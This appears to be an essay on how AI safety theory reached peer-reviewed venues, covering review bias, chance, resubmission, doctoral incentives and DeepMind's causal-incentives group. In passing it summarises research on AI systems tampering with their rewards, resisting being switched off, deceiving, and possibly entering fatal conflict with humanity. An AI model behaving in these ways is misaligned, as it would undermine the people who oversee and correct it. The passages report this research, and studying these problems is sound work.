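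Area chairs read the papers and may notice merits that the scores don't reflect, so an acceptance gap at equal scores doesn't prove that they are unfair. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore looked at later citations. If less prestigious authors had to meet a higher standard, their accepted papers should have been better on average. Instead, those papers received fewer citations than accepted papers from top institutions with the same scores. This is evidence against a higher standard, although prestige itself also attracts citations. Area chairs may have used a known affiliation as a sign of quality. That sign may be accurate, but double-blind review is meant to keep affiliation out of the decision.

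Zhao and colleagues looked at the reviewers' ratings instead. Authors from higher-ranked institutions received higher ratings whether or not a preprint was available, as one would expect if they write better papers. Ratings rose more steeply with rank when there was a preprint, but the extra rise was only 0.06 to 0.19 points on a ten-point scale over the whole range of institutions. It was statistically significant when they ranked papers by the average for all authors' institutions, but not when they used only the first author's. They regard these figures as an upper limit, because authors who post early tend to come from better-known institutions.

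They also had five AI models rate 600 of the submissions, changing only a line that described the author. Four of the models rated submissions 0.2 to 0.6 points higher when the line described "a senior researcher well known in the field" than when it described a less established one. This is weak evidence about human reviewers, who rarely see such a blunt label. It matters more directly if reviewers have their reports written by a model that can find out who wrote the paper.

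Reviewers can also guess who wrote an anonymous paper. Tomkins and colleagues cite software that guessed correctly 40–50% of the time from clues such as citations, and about 80% of the time for authors with at least 100 earlier publications. Human guesses are often wrong, but a distinctive research programme makes guessing easier, and in 2016 few groups were writing about machines that infer human goals in order to be safe. A reviewer who knew Russell's talks could have made a good guess about who wrote CIRL without searching for it.

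Blind review doesn't remove the improvements an experienced professor makes by helping to plan, cut and rewrite a paper. If CHAI's papers did well because its students learned to write for these conferences, even perfect anonymity would have left most of the advantage in place. Studies that compare papers with the same scores don't measure this advantage, because better writing will already have raised the scores.

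### How much Russell's name could have helped at NIPS

Tomkins and colleagues report that the double-blind rules of NIPS 2016 allowed reviewers to review a paper they already knew from its preprint. The ICLR studies find a prestige effect only for papers with preprints, and CIRL had one.

The ICLR figures suggest that Berkeley's name helped only modestly. If a known affiliation adds 3.4 percentage points to a borderline paper's chances, a group gains about one extra acceptance for every thirty borderline papers it submits, and no group was submitting that much AI safety theory in 2016. Russell's fame may have helped more. A reviewer who recognised the paper might have responded as the WSDM reviewers did to famous names, though the reviews give little sign of this. Reputation could have changed the decision on CIRL, since small effects matter most for borderline papers, but it can't plausibly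 explain a difference between institutions in main-track acceptances that lasted for years.

The same evidence is fairly encouraging for researchers at an unknown nonprofit. If they submit to a double-blind conference and post the preprint after the decision, the ICLR gap they face is about 0.2 points, close to nothing. Waiting would lose them several months of early readers. At a single-blind conference, delaying the preprint wouldn't hide their identity, because every reviewer would see their names.

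*The present and future of peer review* points out that small advantages from bias can still add up over a career. The same applies to a new subject, because one early acceptance gives later authors a reviewed paper to cite.

### The chaperone effect

Experience with a particular venue may matter separately from fame. In *The chaperone effect in scientific publishing*, Sekara, Deville and colleagues (2018) examined 6.1 million papers published in 386 journals between 1960 and 2012. They treated the last author of each paper as the senior one, as many sciences do, and sorted senior authors by their history at the same journal. New senior authors had never published there, chaperoned ones had published there only in a junior position, and established ones had already been last author there.

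Sekara and colleagues divided the number of chaperoned senior authors by the number of new ones. A journal with 60 chaperoned and 40 new senior authors, for example, has a ratio of 1.5. Some authors would count as chaperoned by chance, because people who write many papers end up in every position on the author list. The researchers therefore shuffled the order of names on each paper at random and calculated the ratio again. If the shuffled ratio is 1.0, the chaperone effect is 1.5/1.0, or 1.5. A value above 1 means that senior authors had previously published in the journal in a non-senior position more often than a random order of names would produce.

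The average was 0.73 in mathematics, 0.91 in physics, 1.01 in chemistry, 1.21 in medicine and 1.41 in biology. It was highest, at 1.68, in interdisciplinary journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. The low figure for mathematics is partly an artefact, because mathematicians usually list authors alphabetically, so being listed last does not indicate seniority.

Repeated apprenticeship also seemed to help at *Nature*. About 10% of researchers with one junior paper there later became a senior author in the journal, compared with nearly 20% of those with four. At *Physical Review D*, a specialist physics journal, the figure was 25% regardless of how many junior papers they had. Sekara and colleagues suggest that people learn unwritten skills from a senior colleague, such as how to frame a result for a journal's readers or answer its editors. These skills would help their papers even if reviewers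 didn't know who wrote them.

Newcomers' papers in *Nature* received about half as many citations as those of chaperoned and established authors. The researchers had expected newcomers' papers to be unusually good, because newcomers seemed to find it harder to get in. As at ICLR, outsiders don't seem to have faced a higher bar. Chaperoned authors may have learned something useful, or strong students may have chosen strong mentors.

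It's unclear which of these values would fit AI safety theory. The work is mathematical, which suggests a weak effect, but its authors aimed at large general conferences, which resemble *Nature* in having readers from many specialities. Sekara and colleagues studied neither computer science nor conferences. They also had no data on rejected papers, so they couldn't tell whether newcomers were rejected more often or submitted less often. A chaperone effect in AI safety would show up after CIRL, when students such as Hadfield-Menell began to submit papers as senior authors.

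### How much is chance

In 2014 NIPS sent some of its papers to two separate groups of reviewers to see how often they would agree. Tran and colleagues report that about 43% of accepted papers would be accepted again if the conference repeated its review, while Tomkins and colleagues give a range of 38% to 64%. If a conference accepted a quarter of its papers by lottery, a second lottery would pick 25% of the winners again. Reviewers did better than that, but if the 43% figure is right, an accepted paper would probably be rejected the second time. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite NeurIPS's experiments as evidence that decisions on marginal papers are noisy.

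Tran and colleagues used simulation to estimate the chance that an accepted ICLR paper would be accepted again. They drew each simulated paper's quality from the real average scores, added disagreement typical of real reviewers, and made the decision twice. The chance fell from 75% in 2017 to 66% in 2020. These figures are probably too high, because chance had already widened the spread of the average scores used as true quality. The figure for theory papers was 68%, slightly higher than for most, while for computer vision papers it was 59%. Using five reviewers instead of two would have added only about three percentage points, since area chairs also disagree about how good a paper must be to get in.

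Chance on this scale has a large effect compared with most estimates of the effect of prestige under double-blind review. Another committee could easily have rejected CIRL, which had four lukewarm reviews, and some safety papers that stayed in workshops might have reached the main track with different reviewers. Two equally good papers that each have a one-in-four chance of acceptance will receive different decisions 37.5% of the time. A single pair of papers on the same problem, one accepted and one rejected, is therefore weak evidence that the authors' institutions made the difference.

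## Why doctoral students submit to conferences

Because researchers can't choose their reviewers, they improve their chances of publication by writing more papers and resubmitting rejected ones. Doctoral students have unusually strong reasons to do both. They have a few years to finish a thesis and build a publication record, and employers who can't follow their proofs can still judge them by the number of papers they have had accepted.

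### Degree rules and hiring

Some universities won't award a doctorate without publications. The Technion in Israel requires a first-author paper at an A* conference before the thesis defence, according to *Beyond Journals* (2026), a study of how Hungary evaluates computer scientists. A* is the top grade in CORE, a ranking of computer science conferences, and about 6% of conferences have it. Lanzhou University's *Graduation Requirements* accept one paper at a China Computer Federation class A venue or three at lesser venues, among other routes. Papers at class B conferences count only if the student presented them at the main conference, which presumably excludes workshop papers. Korea University's *Regulations and standards for graduation* require two first-author articles in indexed journals but let students substitute papers from listed conferences.

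KAIST, a technical university in South Korea, once required its computing students to publish in a recognised journal or conference but has since abolished the rule. Its students probably still want papers, because employers look for them. *Beyond Journals* describes a conflict between rules and custom in Hungary, where students mainly need journal articles to earn a doctorate and win grants at home, but need papers at top conferences for an international career.

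None of these four sets of rules applied to the three researchers whose careers appear below, so the evidence on hiring, which is mostly anecdotal, is more relevant to them. *Everyone Else Does It* (2025), an interview study of why computing researchers post preprints, includes a complaint that employers offering internships or full-time jobs just look through an applicant's résumé, and quotes the view that "You need three or more papers from top-tier conferences to get a job." That is an impression, and some employers surely hire people with fewer, but students who believe it will aim for at least three. At an acceptance rate of 25%, three acceptances take twelve submissions on average.

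*Gender, Productivity, and Prestige in Computer Science Faculty Hiring Networks* (2016) measured new professors' output by counting their publications up to a year after they started. Its database mixes journal articles, conference papers and workshop papers, so the count can't show how much more a main-track paper helps a candidate for an academic post.

Workshop papers may now be worth less. Raffel (2026) reports in *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era* that coding agents can produce workshop-quality papers with little human help. If employers notice, students will have more reason to aim for the main track.

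### How the incentive shapes the research

A student who needs several papers in a few years will prefer a question that can be divided into papers. *Risky Business* (Musser, 2026) describes Brandon Ogbunu, now an evolutionary biologist at Yale, visiting graduate schools in 2003. A prospective adviser told him to pick a virus family, work on it, pick a related family and then apply for a grant to start a laboratory, and Ogbunu wondered where the risk was in that plan.

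Assistance games suit a thesis built from conference papers quite well. Fisac and his colleagues, for example, could write a new paper by dropping the assumption that the person is perfectly rational. Agent foundations is harder to divide into nine-page papers, because a partial answer may look pointless to a reviewer who hasn't read the rest of the research programme.

Students also have reason to include something reviewers can check, which varies by field. *The Trust Paradox* (2026), a small interview study, found that all three of its participants in natural-language processing felt pressure from reviewers to compare their methods with the best existing models. The systems and privacy researchers it interviewed did not, because work in their fields is judged on formal proofs and guarantees. A safety paper at a general conference may get reviewers from either background, so it makes sense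 to include both a theorem and a small experiment, as CIRL did.

Much of the value of safety theory lies in its definitions, though, and these are harder to check than proofs. A reviewer can't prove, for example, that a definition of human control describes what people want. An author may therefore add a theorem, which reviewers can check, even if it contributes little to the idea. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) criticised mathematics that impresses readers without clarifying anything, and suggested misaligned incentives as one cause of the field's bad habits. CIRL's theorems did not impress its reviewers much, but nothing in the reviews suggests that the paper would have fared better without them.

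Deadlines also affect the work. Synced (2020) reported a complaint by Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, that machine-learning researchers rush their papers to meet a deadline every two months. In *Time to rethink the publication process in machine learning*, Bengio argued that repeated feedback from journal reviewers should produce better results. This seems right for long proofs, which few people can check properly in the week before a deadline. But a deadline also forces a student to decide what the result is and write it down. Without one, a student can leave a promising idea half-finished for years.

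### The arithmetic of resubmission

If a paper has probability p of acceptance at each submission, and the outcomes are independent, then all n submissions fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.25 and n = 3, the chance of at least one acceptance is 1 − 0.75³, or 58%. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) gives ICLR's overall acceptance rate for 2017 to 2025 as 31%, and at that rate the chance over three submissions is 67%.

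Resubmitting rejected papers can matter more than prestige. A group that submits every paper up to three times would get more than twice as many into a main track as an equally good group that gives up after one rejection, whereas the prestige gaps at ICLR were a few percentage points at most.

Whether an author should keep trying depends on what else the author could do with the paper. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review*, modelled authors who choose between a prestigious conference and a certain but smaller reward, such as posting a preprint. Let the preprint be worth 1 and the conference paper V, and let each round of delay multiply the value of later success by δ. The value U of submitting until the paper gets in satisfies

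U = pV + (1 − p)δU, and therefore U = pV / (1 − δ(1 − p)).

If p is 0.25 and δ is 0.9, U is about 0.77V, and the author should submit whenever the conference paper is worth more than 1.3 preprints. If p is only 0.05, the threshold rises to about 2.9 preprints. A student who values a main-track paper at three preprints should therefore submit even with a 5% chance of acceptance, while a researcher whose employer values the two almost equally shouldn't submit even with a 25% chance. Their decisions can differ even if both judge the paper's quality correctly.

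In the simplest version of the model, authors know how good their papers are and learn nothing from a rejection. They either post the preprint at once or resubmit until they succeed. Zhang and colleagues point out that a conference then accepts papers below its nominal standard, because a patient author eventually gets generous reviewers. Real students are less patient, since three attempts on the NeurIPS schedule take more than a year, and a student in the last year of a doctorate may have time for only one or two.

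The 58% figure is also too high for most weak papers, because 25% is an average over strong and weak ones. For example, the average would be 25% if half of all papers had a 45% chance at each attempt and the other half had a 5% chance.

| Type of paper | Chance at each attempt | At least one acceptance in three |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 45% | 83% |
| Weak | 5% | 14% |
| Average of the two | 25% at first | 49% |

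The formula with p = 0.25 gives the weak paper a 58% chance of acceptance, but its real chance is 14%. The average chance is also below 58%, because strong papers are accepted early and the resubmitted papers are increasingly weak. A paper of unknown quality has a 25% chance on its first submission, about 20% after one rejection and 15% after two. Attempts can also be linked more directly, since a narrow subject has few qualified reviewers and the same person may receive the paper twice.

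Rejection seems to carry some information about quality. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, studied 10,625 papers that ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024. Those with the highest average review scores later received more citations than a random selection of the rejected papers would have. A student whose paper narrowly missed acceptance therefore has better reason to try again than one whose reviewers all disliked it.

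Authors can raise their chance of acceptance by revising. *How Visualization PhD Students Cope with Paper Rejections* (2020) found that eleven participants had further improved papers that were rejected more than once. Five had moved to lower-rated venues, and none mentioned abandoning a paper. One told the interviewers, "My attitude is 'this will get in somewhere, eventually'." This attitude is common among current doctoral students, but a study like this is likely to miss those who left.

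Other authors change little when they resubmit. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) followed 446 papers that authors resubmitted to ICLR after a reviewer raised an ethical concern. In 217 cases the authors changed nothing related to the concern, and in another 153 they mainly changed how they framed or discussed it. Authors may take technical objections more seriously because those are more likely to get the paper rejected again.

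The evidence on how resubmitted papers fare is mixed. *Analyzing the Machine Learning Conference Review Process* (2020) found that papers online for more than three months before the ICLR deadline had higher acceptance rates than newer ones. Many of these had probably been rejected elsewhere, although some may just have been finished early. Reviewers who know that a paper was rejected before may judge it more harshly, and *Prior and Prejudice* (2020) reports this bias among novice reviewers. In 2020, NeurIPS required authors to declare what they had changed since a rejection, which made earlier rejections harder to hide.

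The fullest record of what happens to rejected papers comes from NIPS 2014. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) traced 680 of the 1,264 papers the conference rejected. AAAI, a large general AI conference, later accepted 72 of them, and AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, accepted 57. ICML, ICLR and later editions of NIPS accepted 61 between them, about 5% of the 1,264. This is far below what the formula would give, though many authors may not have resubmitted to those three conferences, and some papers surely appeared under new titles. The most cited of the rejected papers has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

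According to *Position* (2025), which proposes a conference track for critiques of published papers, NeurIPS rejected a 2024 paper by Qi and colleagues on the safety training of language models. The senior author said that the key contributions didn't change significantly before the next submission. ICLR accepted the paper and gave it a best-paper award, and it would have received neither if Qi and colleagues had settled for a preprint after the rejection.

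### Three careers

Dylan Hadfield-Menell was three years into his Berkeley doctorate when NIPS accepted CIRL in 2016. In 2017 he and the three advisers who had co-written CIRL published *The Off-Switch Game*, on when a robot would let a person switch it off, at IJCAI, another leading AI conference. He was also first author of *Inverse Reward Design*, which appeared at NIPS that year. It treats the reward a designer writes down as evidence of what the designer wanted. All three papers, which made up much of his doctoral work, start from a machine that is uncertain about human goals. He finished in 2021 and became an assistant professor at MIT.

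Tom Everitt took his doctorate at the Australian National University under Marcus Hutter, known for a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. His 2016 paper on self-modification, written with Filan, Hutter and another colleague, appeared at a small conference on artificial general intelligence. In 2017 he published *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, on agents whose reward signal may be wrong, at IJCAI, a larger conference. His co-authors included Hutter and Shane Legg of DeepMind, a former doctoral student of Hutter's. Hutter's connections may have helped Everitt both reach the larger conference and collaborate with industry. Everitt then joined DeepMind, where he led the work on causal incentives.

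Ryan Carey worked in two of the settings compared here. He wrote a critique of CIRL while at MIRI, posted it in 2017 and presented it in 2018 at a conference on AI, ethics and society. He later moved to Oxford for a doctorate and was the second author of *Agent Incentives*, published at AAAI in 2021. The doctorate alone may not explain the move to a larger venue, because his subject and co-authors also changed, and DeepMind's part in the later paper may have mattered as much as Oxford's. His earlier paper also shows that a MIRI researcher could get work through peer review.

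All three are well known because their papers succeeded. A student who spent four years on safety theory, published little and left for a software job would be much harder to find, so these careers can't show how risky the choice was at the start.

### Currie and Larks on risk

In *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science*, Currie (2018) argued that professional science discourages the kind of research that extreme risks require. He distinguished "cold" searches, which methodically examine ideas close to what researchers already believe, from "hot" searches, which jump to distant possibilities. Unprecedented risks require hot searches because there is little past evidence to build on and nobody knows in advance which questions will matter.

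Scientists depend on their peers for publication, grants and jobs, and those peers share assumptions about which questions are respectable. Interdisciplinary papers often appear in less prestigious journals, and merely taking a disreputable idea seriously can damage a scientist's reputation. The head of a large laboratory who takes a risk also endangers the careers of everyone who works there. Currie cites an estimate that only three or four in a hundred British doctoral students will get a permanent university post, and he thinks people facing such odds will avoid hurting their chances further.

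Larks, a pseudonymous reviewer of AI safety research for donors, found most of this convincing in 2018 but thought scarce professorships have the opposite effect. Larks compared an academic career to a call option, the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. If that price is well above the share's current price, the option pays only if the share rises a lot. The holder therefore prefers a volatile share, since a large fall costs them no more than a small one.

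Suppose each student's final record gets a score, and scores follow a bell curve. Safe topics average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and unusual topics average 40 with a standard deviation of 25. If employers hire everyone above 45, a student with a safe topic has a 69% chance of being hired and a student with an unusual one has a 42% chance. If there are so few posts that candidates need 75, the chances are 0.6% and 8%, so the unusual topic gives the student a better chance despite its lower average.

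O'Connor (2019), in *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, found something similar in a simulation of 100 laboratories. Conservative laboratories succeeded 80% of the time and earned one unit of credit for each success. Risky laboratories succeeded less often but earned more when they did. At each step an old laboratory closed, and the most successful of a random sample produced a new one of the same type. In one set of runs, risky and conservative science spread equally often when the expected credit from a risky project was only about 0.5, against 0.8 for a conservative one. A few risky laboratories did so well that they founded many others, and stronger competition increased this effect. Currie acknowledged the result and said it should make people hesitate before blaming competition for conservatism.

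The effect depended on whether students could repeat their adviser's success. When each student of a risky laboratory faced the risk anew, conservative science tended to win. O'Connor also warned that her model omits the pressure on young researchers to publish quickly on their own, which may favour dependable projects. For this reason, Heesen's model in *The credit incentive to be a maverick* includes speed alongside impact and the chance of success. A doctoral student has time for several short projects but perhaps only one long, risky one.

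Larks's argument also requires unusual work to have more variable results, and the evidence from peer review is mixed. Wang cites a study of 49 journals in which reviewers disagreed about as much over novel papers as over conventional ones, and an experiment in which 605 reviewers' scores varied more for riskier proposals. He also cites research showing that evaluators give lower scores to work far from their own. If unusual papers mostly get lower scores without a wider spread, a student who writes them is likely to do worse and has little chance of doing much better. Results might still vary more later, in citations or in the attention an idea attracts.

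Currie's argument implies that students in safety theory will choose problems close to established methods and leave the rest to people who don't need academic jobs. Larks's implies that a crowded job market will lead some students to strange problems, where a few will succeed conspicuously and many will fail. The published work seems to fit Currie's argument better, since assistance games and causal incentive analysis both extend models that reviewers already knew. But Hadfield-Menell took up a subject few of his peers worked on and got one of the scarce professorships.

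He took less risk than it appears, because roboticists could also use CIRL. Later students could reuse the model too, the condition under which risky work spread in O'Connor's simulation. A student who tried to replace the standard theory of rational agents would have had neither advantage, and Larks's argument would support that choice only for someone whose career could survive finishing a doctorate with nothing to publish.

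## DeepMind: a company lab that rewarded papers

By 2024 a small group at DeepMind around Tom Everitt had published theoretical papers on AI safety at AAAI, NeurIPS and ICLR. These salaried researchers didn't need publications to finish a degree, and the company couldn't sell proofs about causal diagrams. It still had good reasons to let them publish, though some of these weakened once it was competing to sell language models.

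### Why a company published its research

DeepMind probably rewarded papers mainly to help it recruit. It wanted people who could have become professors, and such people expect to publish. A former engineer quoted in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) said that anyone who joined before 2023 "thought they were joining an AI research lab". Zeki Data, a company that tracks where AI researchers work, regards publishing as one of the lab's most important attractions for research-minded staff.

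Papers also help researchers who may want to change jobs. Another employer can read a paper and see who wrote it, but can't inspect the code and memos that make up the rest of a company researcher's work. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* cites an anonymous DeepMind source's view that a ban on publishing ends a researcher's career. This seems exaggerated for engineers who have trained large models, since rivals compete to hire them for that experience. It is closer to the truth for theorists, who produce little except papers.

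Papers plausibly counted towards promotion inside DeepMind, because a manager who can't judge a proof can treat conference acceptance as an outside opinion, much as employers do when hiring new doctoral graduates. But this is harder to establish, because the anonymous source was worried about careers in general, and the remark doesn't show how DeepMind decided promotions.

Publishing also built the company's reputation. More than 2 million researchers in 190 countries have used AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. AlphaFold2 won Demis Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper a share of a Nobel prize. Safety theory can't bring that much fame, but it lets a company point to serious work on the dangers of its own technology. Google could afford to wait for such benefits.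 Its cash let DeepMind's scientists do speculative research without worrying as much about revenue, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026).

A company risks more by publishing research that rivals can use. Google researchers developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and published it. Google was slow to profit from it, as Sherwood News points out, while other companies built products on it. A rival gains almost nothing it can sell from a theorem about incentives, so safety theory should have been among the easiest work for DeepMind to release, at least when it didn't embarrass the company.

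In 2022 Marcus Hutter, who had supervised Everitt's doctorate and by then worked at DeepMind, co-wrote a paper with Oxford researchers about AI systems that seek reward. They concluded that such a system could end up in a conflict with humanity that would be "fatal" if humanity lost. The peer-reviewed *AI Magazine* published the paper. After a headline described it as a DeepMind researcher's work, DeepMind said it had not been involved and that Hutter had contributed only in his university role, according to Vice's *DeepMind Says It Had Nothing to Do With Research Paper*. The company called the DeepMind affiliation printed on the paper an error.

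DeepMind seems more likely to have reacted to the headline than to the subject. A year earlier, Hutter, Everitt and two other DeepMind researchers had published a paper in the philosophy journal *Synthese* on how a learning agent might tamper with its own reward. DeepMind also told Vice that many of its staff held professorships and did separate academic research through their universities, so some of them had another way to publish.

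In 2020, Google demanded that Timnit Gebru, who worked there on AI ethics, retract a paper about large AI models and take her name off it. It then fired her, according to Vice. A company can withdraw its researchers' freedom to publish at any time, whereas tenure gives professors some protection.

### From a workshop to AAAI

The Causal Incentives Working Group uses causal models to study what AI agents have reason to do. Its website lists 20 papers from its first years to 2024. The table sorts them by where they appeared.

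| Outlet | Papers |
|---|---|
| AAAI | 5 |
| NeurIPS and ICLR | 3 |
| Specialist conferences on agents, uncertainty and rationality | 4 |
| Journals | 3 |
| A conference on scientific software | 1 |
| Workshop | 1 |
| Preprint, or no venue listed | 3 |

This is a strong record for theoretical work, but the group rarely published at the three conferences described at the start, with two papers at NeurIPS, one at ICLR and none at ICML. AAAI was its regular venue. The specialist conferences also suited it, because their reviewers are more likely to know influence diagrams and game theory. The list contains no rejections, so we can't tell from it whether the group had an unusually high acceptance rate or submitted a lot of papers.

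In 2019 Everitt and three DeepMind colleagues, including Shane Legg, presented *Modeling AGI safety frameworks with causal influence diagrams* at a workshop on AI safety. That year's preprint on single decisions and a later paper by Ryan Carey, Eric Langlois, Everitt and Legg both contributed to *Agent Incentives*, which AAAI published in its main track in 2021. Everitt at DeepMind, Carey at Oxford and Langlois at Toronto shared first authorship of that paper.

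*Agent Incentives* gives graphical tests for four concepts. The paper's example of a university that predicts applicants' grades helps to separate them.

- A variable has value of information if the system could do better by observing it before deciding. An applicant's earlier marks usually have it.
- A system has a response incentive if doing as well as possible requires its decision to change when the variable changes. If the best predictor responds to an applicant's race, even indirectly through the school she attended, the university should worry about discrimination.
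- A variable has value of control if the system could do better were it able to set the variable. A system that could give every student the same grade would find grades very easy to predict.
- A system has a control incentive if it can gain by influencing the variable through the decision it actually makes.

Value of control and a control incentive are easy to confuse. If nobody acts on the predictions, they can't affect the grades, so grades have value of control but the system has no control incentive. If the university gives extra teaching to students with low predicted grades, the diagram gains an arrow from the prediction to the grade, and the system may benefit from predictions that change how students perform.

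In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (AAAI 2022), Sebastian Farquhar, Carey and Everitt considered how to remove an unwanted incentive once it has been found. They asked how to make a system pursue a goal without using every available means, for example how to increase a user's engagement without manipulating them.

Suppose a recommender shows a user one post today and another tomorrow. A moderate post has a 50% chance of a click today and doesn't change her opinions, so tomorrow's post also has a 50% chance. A polarising post has only a 40% chance today but changes her opinions, which raises tomorrow's chance to 70%. The moderate post earns 1.0 expected clicks over the two days and the polarising one earns 1.1, so a system that maximises clicks will polarise her. The designers could instead count tomorrow's clicks as if her opinions had stayed the same. The polarising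 post would then score 0.4 + 0.5, or 0.9, and the system would choose the moderate one, which still scores 1.0.

Besides the original diagram, this solution requires designers to decide which routes to exclude and to estimate what an unmanipulated user would have clicked on. They never observe those clicks if the system has already influenced the user.

Two other papers from the group appeared at AAAI in 2022. Chris van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt extended the test for value of information to problems with more than one decision. Carolyn Ashurst, Carey, Silvia Chiappa and Everitt studied how a system can have an incentive to make unfair predictions even when it learns from fair labels. The second paper could interest researchers in algorithmic fairness who were not particularly concerned about advanced AI.

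### How the working group joined students to the lab

Everitt is an author of 18 of the 20 papers. Many of the other authors come from universities. Lewis Hammond and James Fox, for example, were doctoral students at Oxford, where they worked with the professors Michael Wooldridge and Alessandro Abate on extending the diagrams to games with several agents. Francis Rhys Ward and Matt MacDermott were doctoral students at Imperial College London and published with Everitt and Francesco Belardinelli, who taught at Imperial.

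The arrangement suited both sides. The students needed publications and had time for difficult proofs, while Everitt's post let him stay with one subject for years as students finished their degrees and left. Because Oxford and Imperial already employed the professors and admitted the students, DeepMind could support a much larger research programme than its own safety staff could have managed.

New members didn't need a job at DeepMind. On its website, the group invites anyone working on a related topic to contact Everitt about joining its meetings. It also offers a reading list, a package for drawing the diagrams, and software for analysing them called PyCID, which Fox, Everitt and others described in a 2021 paper. Members gave a tutorial at UAI, a conference on uncertainty in AI, in 2023. A student could therefore learn the method and start on an open problem without first inventing a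 notation. The tutorial may have helped the group's later papers, since some attendees probably went on to review for similar conferences.

The change in author order over time resembles the chaperone effect. Legg, a founder of DeepMind, is the last author of four papers, all from the group's early period, including *Agent Incentives*. He isn't an author of any of the twelve papers dated 2022 or later. Everitt seems to have moved quickly from publishing with a senior colleague to taking that role himself. He was the first author of *Agent Incentives* and the last author of all three of the group's AAAI papers in 2022.

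AAAI 2021 also accepted *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, by Langlois and Everitt alone. It examines what happens when a person overrides a learning agent's choices, a problem DeepMind had helped to raise in *Safely Interruptible Agents*. Standard learning algorithms make different causal assumptions, so they can learn different behaviour from the same interventions. The paper's acceptance without Legg as a co-author suggests his name wasn't essential, though reviewers wouldn't officially have known the names on either paper.

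The group depended heavily on Everitt, much as CHAI depended on Russell. The website's selection of papers may exaggerate this dependence, since a group's own list will naturally favour its organiser's work. Members could also succeed without him. In 2023, Fox, MacDermott, Hammond, Paul Harrenstein, Abate and Wooldridge won the best-paper award at TARK, a conference on rationality and knowledge, for a paper on games in which agents forget earlier information. Once the framework existed, university researchers could extend it without a co-author from the lab staff who had founded the group.

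### Agents, deception and causal models

The group's later papers moved closer to the central questions of AI safety. In *Discovering Agents*, published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023, Zachary Kenton of DeepMind and five co-authors asked how to tell whether a system contains an agent. They answered, roughly, that an agent would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A rock would fall the same way whatever its landing caused, but a heating controller that learns by trial and error would learn the opposite rule if someone rewired the "on" switch to cool the room. This matters for the earlier work because an analyst who leaves an agent out of the diagram may miss its incentives.

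*Honesty Is the Best Policy*, by Ward, Everitt, Belardinelli and Francesca Toni, appeared at NeurIPS the same year. It defined intention and deception in causal terms and gave graphical tests for them. It also included experiments with learning agents and language models, so reviewers had something to assess besides the definitions. Carey and Everitt's *Human Control*, at UAI in 2023, compared definitions of human control, including versions of corrigibility (broadly, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it). It examined what each definition guarantees for human autonomy and which algorithms could satisfy it.

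The group's most prominent success was *Robust agents learn causal world models*, by Jonathan Richens and Everitt, both at DeepMind. ICLR published it in 2024 and gave it an honourable mention for its outstanding-paper award. Richens, Rory Beard and Daniel Thompson had argued in *Counterfactual Harm* (NeurIPS 2022) that an agent needs to understand causes to avoid harm reliably when conditions change. The ICLR paper generalised the point from harm to performance, showing that an agent that keeps doing well under a wide enough range of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment.

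For example, suppose an agent must decide whether to treat a patient. It scores 1 if it treats an ill patient or leaves a healthy one alone, and 0 otherwise. Patients are normally ill with probability p, but an experimenter tells the agent that she will cure the patient beforehand with probability q. The patient is then still ill with probability (1 − q)p, and the agent should treat if this is more than one half.

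Suppose the agent treats when q is below 0.375 and stops when it is above. At the switching point (1 − 0.375)p = 0.5, so p is 0.8. The experimenter has worked out the illness rate from the agent's choices alone, so the agent must have contained this information in some form.

She can find causes in the same way. She prevents the patient's exposure to a virus, tells the agent and looks for the new switching point. If the point drops to about 0.17, the agent is acting as if the chance of illness had fallen to 60%, so it treats exposure as a cause of illness. She then lowers another patient's fever with a drug. If the switching point stays at 0.375, the agent treats fever as a symptom. An agent that had learned only that fever and illness go together would wrongly conclude that the patient was probably healthy and make bad decisions.

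The theorem applies only to agents that perform well under many different interventions. It therefore doesn't show that a particular language model has a causal model, since the language model may fail when conditions change. But the result interests people outside AI safety. Many researchers at ICLR want systems that still work when the data change, so they could value the theorem, just as roboticists could value CIRL.

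The group had less success publishing on a subject closer to agent foundations. In 2023, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli used causal diagrams to distinguish competing theories of rational decision, but the website lists the paper only as a preprint. They worked in the same places as the researchers who wrote the published papers. This is only one paper, and they may not have tried hard to publish it, but it fits the suspicion that some topics are hard to publish whoever writes about them.

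### The publication rules of 2025

On 1 April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its staff to publish. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former research scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). They described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, intended to protect the company's position in AI. Nolan reports that the rules included a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) adds that staff needed several approvals before they could publish.

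DeepMind also blocked some papers outright. According to ITdaily, these included papers with sensitive information about Gemini, Google's family of language models, and papers that compared Gemini unfavourably with its competitors. The company sometimes held back work on weaknesses in other companies' systems because it didn't want to appear hostile. Some researchers left over the restrictions.

DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to research outside the company. The anonymous sources may have been unusually dissatisfied, particularly those who had already left, but DeepMind defended the changes and didn't deny them, so the main point doesn't seem to be in dispute. The chief executive of the AI startup Iris.ai told The Next Web that the decision marked the end of an era of openness. That overstates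 the effect of rules that, as reported, delay or block only some papers.

ITdaily traces the change to 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, and began to prioritise product development over research. Other companies have moved in the same direction. Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* describes AI companies withholding research they might once have shared.

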